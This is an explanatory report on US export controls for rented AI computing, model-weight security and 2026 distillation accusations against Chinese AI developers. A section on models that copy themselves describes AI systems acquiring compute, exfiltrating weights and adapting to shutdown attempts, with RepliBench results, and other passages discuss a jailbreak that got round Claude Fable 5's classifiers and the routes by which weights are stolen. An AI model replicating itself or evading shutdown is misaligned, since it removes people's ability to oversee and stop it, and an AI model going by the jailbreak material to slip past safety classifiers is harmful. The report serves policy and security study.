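In the middle tier, which included Malaysia, orders of up to about 1,700 chips were exempt, and operators that met certain security requirements could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix alone ordered about 52,000 chips, more than the basic allowance for all of Malaysia. The caps would therefore have made it harder to build rental centres for Chinese customers, but they applied equally to centres with no Chinese customers. Nvidia and Oracle opposed the rule.

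In May 2025, the month companies were due to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and issued a warning instead. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, suppliers were to treat a cloud provider that trained models for Chinese companies as a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence use. The provider also risked being added to the Entity List. Ordinary commercial training remained legal under the usual reading of the rules.

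Meanwhile, Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to rented computing. Its sponsor, the New York Republican Michael Lawler, told colleagues that existing controls on physical exports did not cover remote access. The House passed the bill, but it had not become law when the administration acted.

### What the new rule requires

The bureau released "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head. The bureau credited the text to the National Security Council and the Treasury, whose secretary had complained about the delay over Megaspeed.

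The main provision requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers that contain them, when the supplier knows they are going to a data centre where companies from the listed countries can use, or will be able to use, over 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the total processing performance of all the chips added together. The list consists of Macau and about two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as being from a listed place if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese.

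The rule adds together sites whose networks let them share resources and balance workloads as one system, even if they have no dedicated physical connection. A data centre therefore can't stay below the limit by dividing the work among its buildings. Whether a licence is needed can also depend on parties other than the customer who signs the contract. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that a licence may be necessary when, for example, an Indian customer trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

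The bureau left it somewhat unclear how to count access toward the limit. In WilmerHale's summary, the limit applies to the combined access of all the listed companies at a site. On that reading, ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would together exceed it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a limit for each company and advises operators to keep a running total for each group of related customers.

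Chips imported legally can also need a licence later. If a data centre starts providing computing above the limit to a Chinese company, the bureau treats the change of use as a transfer, and the operator must apply even if it had no part in importing the chips. Operators that were already serving such customers on that scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Officials will judge each application separately, whereas they normally refuse licences to sell the same chips directly to Chinese companies.

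The rule exempts systems that only "rank, filter, or suggest commercial products, services, or content", such as an online shop's product suggestions or a social network's ranking of posts. Systems that also generate text, pictures or software don't qualify. Suppliers must report to the bureau when they use the exemption. Katten warns that the exemption conflicts with the rule's introduction, under which operators of recommender systems need a licence after 90 days. Compliance is also hard to check from outside, because the chips that rank videos can also train language models.

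A separate provision now requires a licence to ship advanced chips, whatever their purpose, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely places for diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, but they still need a licence if they rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

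The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. National Law Review explains that chips installed there have not been exported, so the rule doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting them. American authorities can at least inspect these data centres without asking a foreign government, but the 2024 proposal on customer identity would have been more relevant to such sites.

### What 12 million TPP can do

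An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them stay just below the limit and 758 exceed it. Since TPP is speed times bits per operation, dividing by 16 bits gives the speed of the whole allowance:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17

Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they sustain 40 per cent of their rated speed, the total falls to 3 × 10^17 operations a second. Over a year, which has about 31.5 million seconds, the chips would perform around 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly 10^25.

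That is enough for a small model but not for a competitive large one. The initial training of Qwen3-1.7B, at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, would take two weeks. The invented 100-billion-parameter model from the first section would take a little under eight months. Kimi K3, at the rough estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, would take more than two years, compared with 33 days on the 20,000 chips that Moonshot reportedly leased. By then, competitors would have released several newer models. Training with 8-bit numbers could nearly halve these times, since an H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, and the faster rate doesn't raise its TPP.

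Running a finished model is much easier to fit below the limit. The 757 chips would make eleven of the 64-chip installations that Moonshot recommends for K3, with 53 left over. The smaller arrangements described earlier allow many more copies:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Number that exceeds the limit | Copies of K3 below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 47, on 16 chips each |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 20, on 16 chips each |
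| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 27, on 8 chips each |

At the speed one user measured on 16 H200s, 47 copies would produce about 600 million tokens a day, enough to give 6,000 people ten long answers each. A commercial operator would get considerably more from the same chips. The limit therefore hardly affects a company that wants K3 for its own staff, or a small group with a few difficult tasks, but it does affect a Chinese company that wants to serve tens of millions of users from data centres abroad.

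Renting from several unconnected providers also helps with inference far more than with training. Copies of a finished model can work independently, so a company could run 47 copies at one site and 47 at another without connecting them. A training run has to constantly combine the work of all its chips. If a developer linked the sites for training, the sites would probably count as one under the rule, though their operators might not know that the customer had linked them.

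The limit is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule allowed under its exemption for small orders, which was 26.9 million TPP per customer per year. But that exemption covered shipments to ordinary foreign customers, while the new limit applies only to computing for companies that cannot buy the chips at all.

A second test has no minimum size, so it applies even to small data centres. The bureau now says that the words "for an entity" in its 2023 rule have always covered chips for a data centre where a Chinese company is the main remote user, meaning that it uses more than half of the computing power. Chinese customers can together rent 757 H100s in a centre with 10,000 without triggering either test, but a single Chinese customer could trigger the older one by renting 51 in a centre with 100. Someone who wants to run K3 without a licence is therefore better off renting a few servers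 in a large data centre than filling a small one.

The same reading could apply to Megaspeed's rental business. Alibaba's subsidiary Apex had an agreement for 2,248 computing modules. If each held eight H200s, together they would have nearly 24 times the new TPP limit. If Alibaba was the main user of the data centre that housed them, the bureau would now regard the original sale as a violation unless the seller had a licence, even if every server stayed in Malaysia. The bureau encourages companies in that position to report themselves.

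### Checking the customer's customers

A supplier must obtain the data centre's records of who its customers are and who owns or controls them, and be able to show these to the bureau. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. In a sale like the one to Speedmatrix, the server supplier Aivres would have to ask Speedmatrix for its customer list and find out whether any of those customers belonged to a Chinese group.

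The January 2026 US rule on H200 sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the buyer to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The November rule extends such checks to data centres around the world, including those in allied countries.

Lawyers and supporters of the rule disagree about how much work this involves. The law firm Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden on chip designers, cloud companies and data centres. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think-tank, says in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that compliance can be as simple as collecting basic customer information that most companies should already have. Law firms have a financial interest in complicated rules, but Fedasiuk's description covers only the easier part of the work. A data centre can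 look up who owns a direct customer. It is much harder to discover whether a Singapore start-up with no Chinese owner is training a model for somebody in Shanghai, because the operator normally doesn't look at its customers' programs.

Katten therefore recommends contracts that forbid resale and use by listed companies, with a right to audit customers and cut them off. It also advises banks to check for such customers before they lend, since a data centre that loses its largest tenant might be unable to repay. These measures would make it riskier to hide a Chinese customer behind another company, but they would not reliably expose one. The servers' owner can be an unlikely company, such as the drone distributor in the records of Moonshot's alleged deal in Qingyang.

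### Does the bureau have the authority?

For more than a decade the bureau told companies that export law did not cover the sale of computing capacity. Fedasiuk adds that the Commerce Department considered controlling such sales in the mid-2000s, until its lawyers concluded that the department had no power to do so. The bureau lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress described as an expansion of the bureau's authority. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the bureau thought it needed a new law, and doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule.

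The bureau has tried to avoid the difficulty by regulating what happens to the chips. It has long been able to refuse an export because of what the buyer will do with the goods, and a supplier that ships new servers to a data centre for Chinese customers to use is plainly exporting. The bureau's argument is weakest when a data centre imported its chips lawfully and later signs a Chinese customer. The chips stay in place and keep the same owner, but the bureau calls the change of use a transfer. WilmerHale also notes that the 90-day deadline requires existing operators to get a licence, but the rule does not specify which prohibition the licence would lift.

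The new interpretation of the 2023 rule has a similar weakness. Companies that rented chips to Chinese customers before November could point to the bureau's published advice that the service was outside its jurisdiction. But the 2023 rule concerned the sale of the chips rather than the service, so it does not strictly contradict that advice. Legal 500 reads the November rule as narrowing the old exemption for cloud services, which still applies to other uses.

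### Responses abroad and the problem of enforcement

China's foreign ministry called the rule "a typical example of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised necessary measures in response. Fedasiuk thinks China can't consistently retaliate against a rule that takes away smuggled or foreign computing, because it denies that its AI companies depend on such computing. But the ministry objected to American control over business between China and third countries, which it can do without admitting any dependence. China's 2026 decrees on foreign sanctions might also apply to a data centre that breaks a contract with a Chinese customer in order to comply with the US rule.

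Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia said that it welcomed data centres but would not let anyone use the country to get around export controls. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister also promised to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the bureau has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter chip licensing, which gives Malaysia reason to cooperate. But the host countries would bear much of the loss if Chinese customers left, since operators built many of the new data centres for those customers.

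Nobody knows how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad. Fedasiuk notes that Singapore accounted for nearly 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, although no leading AI developer is headquartered there. That figure is weak evidence of Chinese rentals, because many customers use Singapore only for billing. Better evidence comes from particular cases, such as ByteDance's contracts with American clouds, Alibaba's with Megaspeed, and Moonshot's alleged use of GB300s in Thailand. Four racks of GB300s would exceed the new limit.

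Fedasiuk calls the rule a major step but says it's "all going to come down to enforcement". Enforcement is easier in some ways than with smuggled chips, because the data centre stays in one place, its operator keeps bills and usage records, and a provider can end access within minutes. But American officials can examine those records only if the operator or its government cooperates. The responsible agency, which couldn't keep track of Megaspeed's servers, must now monitor their users as well.

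National Law Review remarks that Chinese companies had little reason to divert chips when they could apparently use them remotely and legally. A company that loses its rented cluster may offer more for smuggled servers. The licence requirement for the five countries should make smuggling harder, but only when exporters declare their shipments honestly.

Political will may matter more than any of this. On the day the bureau released the rule, President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. He said he understood both sides of the argument between Treasury and Commerce. A year earlier, his administration had suspended the rule on majority-owned companies as part of a truce with Beijing. It could weaken the new rule without suspending it, because Commerce can approve applications from data centres one at a time.

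## Model weights: theft, export law and withheld releases

Once someone has a copy of a model, its developer can't cut them off, whereas a data centre can cut off a customer who rents chips. The weights are the most compact form of an AI capability because they contain the result of all the computing, data and research that went into training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took thousands of chip-years and $78 million to train. To run a model, someone with the weights needs only chips and the architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $78 million would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because it is short enough for an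 engineer to remember, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights file.

### Why nobody can prove a model is gone

Ordinary training creates hundreds of copies of a model's weights. The invented 100-billion-parameter model used earlier could be trained on 10,000 chips in about 17 days. During training, the developer loads many copies of the model, gives each one different text, and regularly combines the adjustments calculated from all of them. If 64 chips share each copy, the cluster holds 156 copies at once. The developer also saves the weights regularly in case something fails, and saving every three hours would add 139 more copies. That makes nearly 300 copies before the model has any customers, and the later saves are almost as capable as the finished version.

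Selling the model spreads it further. Anthropic, for example, offers its models through its own service and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

An inspector can watch a technician wipe a disk holding a model's weights, but that doesn't show whether another copy exists. Inspectors can track uranium by comparing the amount that enters a plant with the amount that leaves, but copying a file uses nothing up, so weights can't be checked this way. A complete record of copies would have to begin on the first day of training and cover every chip and storage device. Barnett doubts that even tamper-proof logs would be enough, since a developer might still read the weights out of its own hardware.

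He therefore argues that once a developer creates a catastrophically dangerous model, everything it runs should be monitored, with continued surveillance for copies leaving the building. That could still be too late if someone had already taken a copy. He also counts a model as dangerous if it could automate enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor, so the problem could begin before any model is itself a weapon.

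Sharing weights with a few trusted outsiders carries a similar risk. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop a small group from passing a model on, but would find it extremely difficult to confirm that nobody had. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the best of their time. The models came from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Both companies had given copies to selected outsiders, and in each case somebody passed one on.

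### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials, and worked out which attackers could plausibly steal a model's weights. They identified 38 distinct ways of doing it, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They then defined five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker that each should be able to stop:

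| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND based the levels on expert judgement because few thefts are known. It averaged the experts' estimates of how feasible each attack was for each kind of attacker, but most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The ratings are therefore more useful for comparing defences than for predicting how often a company's weights will be stolen.

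Much of the defence consists of keeping the weights in fewer places and letting fewer people read them. Most employees need to use a model but not copy it, so a company can give them an interface that accepts questions and returns answers, and limit access to the file itself to a small, vetted team. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that some developers still keep weights on researchers' own computers and laptops, but expects them to move the files entirely into data centres.

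The size of the file also helps the defender. Kimi K3's released weights take up 1.56 terabytes, while a hundred researchers who each generate 100,000 tokens of text a day need only around 40 megabytes of daily output in total. If their data centre allowed only 1 gigabyte a day to leave, 25 times what they need, copying out a file the size of K3's would take more than four years.

The same limit would shut down a public service. Ten million users with the same habits would draw about 4 terabytes of text a day, more than twice the size of the file. RAND recognises that a company can't fully isolate a model from the internet while selling access to it online. A developer could apply the limit to a model it uses only internally, but the protection would end when the company began selling access to it.

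Outsiders can only estimate how secure a leading company is because, according to the speaker in *Security*, nobody publicly states the companies' security levels. The top level is especially demanding because the attacker may have expertise years ahead of anything publicly known. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write requirements for that level that would still let researchers work productively and could be updated as the technology changes.

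Even perfect protection of the weights would not protect the knowledge of how to train a similar model. A later RAND report explains that this knowledge is much harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

### Models that copy themselves

A model might one day copy its own weights to another computer without permission. Barnett describes future systems that could obtain computing power, install themselves on new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Researchers call this autonomous replication and adaptation. Not every such system would be dangerous, but a dangerous one would be extremely hard to stop. Barnett cites a RAND study of countermeasures as extreme as shutting down the global internet or destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. He notes that some data centres have shielding that might block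 the pulses.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, broke self-replication into smaller tasks in its RepliBench tests of April 2025, such as renting servers, copying weights out of simple security arrangements and keeping a copy running. The best model it tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of 20 at the hardest settings. The models struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably, and the institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

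Success at separate tasks doesn't show that a model could complete the whole sequence against alert defenders. The tested models are now old, so their failures are weak evidence about current ones. Hardware is a more durable obstacle. A model of K3's size would need to find roughly 16 H200s for every copy, use them without the owner noticing, and repeat this each time someone shut a copy down.

### The export control that never took effect

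The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is best known for its limits on chips, but it also contained the first export control on model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. The rule would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute. The 20,000 chips that Moonshot reportedly leases would need almost five months to perform that many operations, and the rough estimate of K3's training compute is less than a quarter of the threshold.

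The control would also have covered some foreign models trained on chips made with American technology. But its exceptions were wide, as BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) shows. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could have moved their weights without a licence to anywhere except places under an American arms embargo, so an American developer could have installed its best model in a Brazilian data centre but not in a Chinese one. The bureau also planned to set security conditions for storing the most advanced models abroad.

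The rule exempted open weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if their training exceeded the threshold. This was sensible, because restricting a model's export achieves little when a foreign customer can download a better one. But it also meant that each control would last only until open models caught up. If the rule had been in force, and officials had judged power by the tests that Moonshot lists, K3's release could have ended the control on GPT-5.5's weights.

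The exemption also meant that a company that could not lawfully send its weights to one customer in Shanghai could have published them for everyone. The rule relied on developers' commercial interest in keeping their best models closed. It did little to prevent theft, except through its security conditions on storage.

The control on weights never took effect, because the Trump administration dropped the whole rule two days before companies had to comply. The administration said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with other countries.

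Most of the public opposition concerned chips. In ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complains that the rule sent a message to 120 countries that they could not necessarily count on American AI, and the European Commission says EU members should be able to buy chips without limits. The control on weights seems to have been abandoned mainly because it was part of the same rule. It stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months, until the rule on rented computing deleted it in November 2026, along with the provision on weights produced abroad, as Holland & Knight explain. That rule added no new control on weights.

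### Claude Mythos and the suspension of Fable 5

Developers can also keep a model's weights private and limit who uses it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), Anthropic considered the model's hacking abilities too powerful for a broad release and wanted to give the companies time to strengthen their defences.

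On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a successor, both using the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with additional safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers, so the public version's weights need as much protection as the restricted version's.

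The public release lasted three days. On 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department, and News Anyway reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

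The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's fuller account at the end of the month, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government also cited a jailbreak found by a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

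The two sides therefore agreed on the cause but not on how serious it was. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which an American order to Anthropic could not affect. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it was losing business while the order stood. But if the results are right, the suspension kept very little from a determined attacker, at least for the reported technique.

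A wider dispute between Anthropic and the administration makes the government's motives harder to judge. In March the Defence Secretary declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally used for firms linked to foreign adversaries. A federal judge later put that decision on hold. No published evidence shows that this dispute caused the June order.

The government began to ease the controls on 26 June, when it approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. The approval letter, which Tech Policy Press quotes, also covered those organisations' foreign employees. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It also promised government testers earlier access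 to future models and proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale is based on how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it.

OpenAI faced a similar request when it launched GPT-5.6 in late June. It initially limited access to "a small group of trusted partners" but warned that such oversight should not become the long-term default.

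### Is an answer an export?

The legal basis for the June order is doubtful. Sending weights abroad is plainly an export, but Fable's users never received the weights, only answers to their questions. Commerce relied partly on the idea of a deemed export, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, and that the bureau decided in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as one.

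The government's best argument is that access to a model makes distillation possible. The essay compares this with ordinary software, where a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. Export law does not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export, so it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot one. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that particular answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to make a controlled item. But the order covered both models as a whole and named no such item.

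Commerce also cited a regulation on military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, though its order applied to citizens of every foreign country. A user sued on 23 June. Reviving the old control on weights would not have solved the problem, because that control covered transferring weights, not using a model over the internet. The November rule on rented computing doesn't solve it either, because it leaves out data centres in the United States.

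### How long can a developer hold back?

The Fable order shows how much control a company keeps over a model it hosts. On the day the order arrived, Anthropic withdrew a product that it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Six weeks later, Moonshot published K3's weights, which no government can now withdraw.

A limited release works only until another developer offers an equivalent model with fewer restrictions. That had already happened for routine work, if Anthropic's tests of Kimi K2.7 are right. But open models had not caught up in advanced hacking, the task that had worried Anthropic most. More than three months after the company began restricting Mythos Preview, the best open model, K3, did far worse than the strongest closed models in the hacking tests described earlier.

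That lag is probably months rather than years, since open models closely follow closed ones on other tasks. How useful those months are depends on what defenders do with them. A large software company with early access to Mythos can find and fix flaws in its own products within weeks. Hospitals and power companies often take much longer to install the fixes, and publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw was. A restricted release therefore helps most if it starts early and includes the organisations that maintain widely used software, though each added partner makes a leak more likely.

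Critics of the June suspension also argued that it gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up. Eighteen days is too short to train a frontier model from scratch, so any gain would have come mainly from customers who switched. A suspension of many months would matter more, because the developer would lose the revenue that pays for its next model while competitors outside the order's reach continued to train theirs.

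Restricting access also reduces the number of accounts through which a competitor could distil the model. This benefit remains even if attackers can find a substitute.

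## Distillation: training one model on another's answers

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government accused most of China's leading AI developers of distilling American models on a huge scale. Anthropic backed its accusations with detailed figures. The White House made the best-known accusation, that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, but published no evidence for it.

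### What the student learns from

After "the patient has a fever and a", a teacher might give "cough" a probability of 60 per cent, "rash" 20 and "headache" 10, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. A developer that distils its own model can use the whole list. For each token, training then reduces this quantity:

loss = −Σ p(w) × log q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match, so the student can learn from one sentence that "rash" is plausible and "piano" is not.

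A competitor's service normally returns only text. If the answer contains "cough", the developer has only that word to train on:

loss = −log q(cough)

This is ordinary training with the teacher's answers in place of human writing. The developer usually does better to collect answers to many different questions than to repeat one. Asking the same question a hundred times and counting how often "rash" came up would give only a rough estimate of that word's probability at one position in one answer.

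Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are the most valuable, because the student can learn the method as well as the result. A teacher can also write exercises, or grade the student's attempts so that the developer can reward the student for high grades. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude as a grader in this way. In the accusations of 2026, "distillation" refers to all of these practices.

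### What transfers well

Reasoning ability transfers well even through text alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. The resulting model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's examples, solved only 47 per cent.

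Distillation can work with few examples. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a similar Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The model's score on the same competition rose from 8 to 15 problems out of 30. On graduate-level science questions, which depend more on knowledge, it rose only from 49 to about 57 per cent. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so they probably taught the model to make better use of what it already knew. Distillation therefore works best for a developer that already has a strong model.

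Facts transfer less well. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style well enough to impress human raters, but barely improved on tests of knowledge. Each answer contains only a few facts, and a student model that lacks the knowledge may still learn to answer confidently.

More worryingly, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that in the company's own research, distillation helped a student with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the collected answers contained little on those subjects. Anthropic gave no test scores and has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but the claim fits the earlier evidence that reasoning transfers broadly. Anthropic adds that its safeguards do not transfer. Some, such as the classifiers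 that check Fable's exchanges, are separate systems that a student could not learn from the answers.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI wrote to the House select committee on China on 12 February. According to The News International, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through outside services that hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since soon after R1 appeared in early 2025. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the letter. In material published with the *Nature* version of its R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek had said that its training data included web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not included such answers deliberately.

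On 23 February Anthropic accused three companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. It says it traced the activity partly through technical records that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Google reported a smaller case of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

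On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, sent government departments a memo describing distillation campaigns that used tens of thousands of accounts, mainly from China. He named no companies, according to Defense One (2026), and conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Asia Times). A day earlier a House committee had advanced a bill to list the companies responsible and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Lawfare doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese developers.

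Kratsios named Moonshot on 22 July, six days after K3's launch. The Tribune's *Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3* quotes his claim that the company built "a sophisticated internal platform" that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which says Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3.

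Anthropic's September report gives much higher figures than its February one:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

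These totals count exchanges rather than training examples. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic also says that over ten days Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and saved at least some for training. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, unknowingly sent surveillance footage to an American company.

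NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to requests for comment sent outside business hours. China's Commerce Ministry has said accusations of industrial-scale distillation have "no factual or legal basis" and has threatened countermeasures if Washington acts on them.

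### Could Moonshot have distilled Fable in time?

The public could use Fable for about 18 days before Moonshot previewed K3 on 16 July. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June, withdrew it on 12 June after the government's order, and restored it on 1 July. ASCII.jp (2026) describes doubts that Moonshot could have distilled Fable on a large scale before the preview, but these doubts treat 1 July as the original release date and so count only 15 days.

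That is long enough to collect useful data. At Moonshot's average rate of 250,000 exchanges a day, a million answers would take four days. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Training on the answers would be quick too. If each answer had 10,000 tokens, there would be 10 billion tokens in total, and training K3 on them once would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. The 20,000 chips that Moonshot reportedly leases could do that in 13 minutes. Even a hundred such runs, to allow for failures and experiments, would take less than a day.

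But Fable can't account for most of K3. By the rough estimate given earlier, K3's initial training would have taken 33 days on that cluster, and K3's preview came only 37 days after Fable's first release. Moonshot almost certainly began before Fable was available. It could have used Fable's answers only to improve a nearly finished model.

The government has not published its evidence for the claim that Moonshot did so. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the claim and credited K3's own technical innovations. The agencies' advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 didn't come out until August 2025. Anthropic's September report doesn't support the specific claim about Fable either. The company says that only one of its distillation cases involved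 Fable, and that Zhipu made that attempt. It says Moonshot's requests went mostly to Opus, an older and weaker line of Claude models.

K3 has also called itself Claude. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found this in a significant share of K3's answers. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude. It doesn't show which Claude model wrote the text or whether Moonshot collected it on purpose, since the web is full of Claude's answers. Anthropic's account also raises the possibility that Moonshot was forwarding requests to Claude at the time, in which case some of the answers may have come from Claude itself. Testing the downloaded weights avoids that problem, but The Insider published its report before Moonshot released them.

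The evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude is therefore fairly strong, though it relies heavily on Anthropic's own records. Concluding that Moonshot distilled Fable in particular requires trusting the government.

### Countermeasures and honest customers

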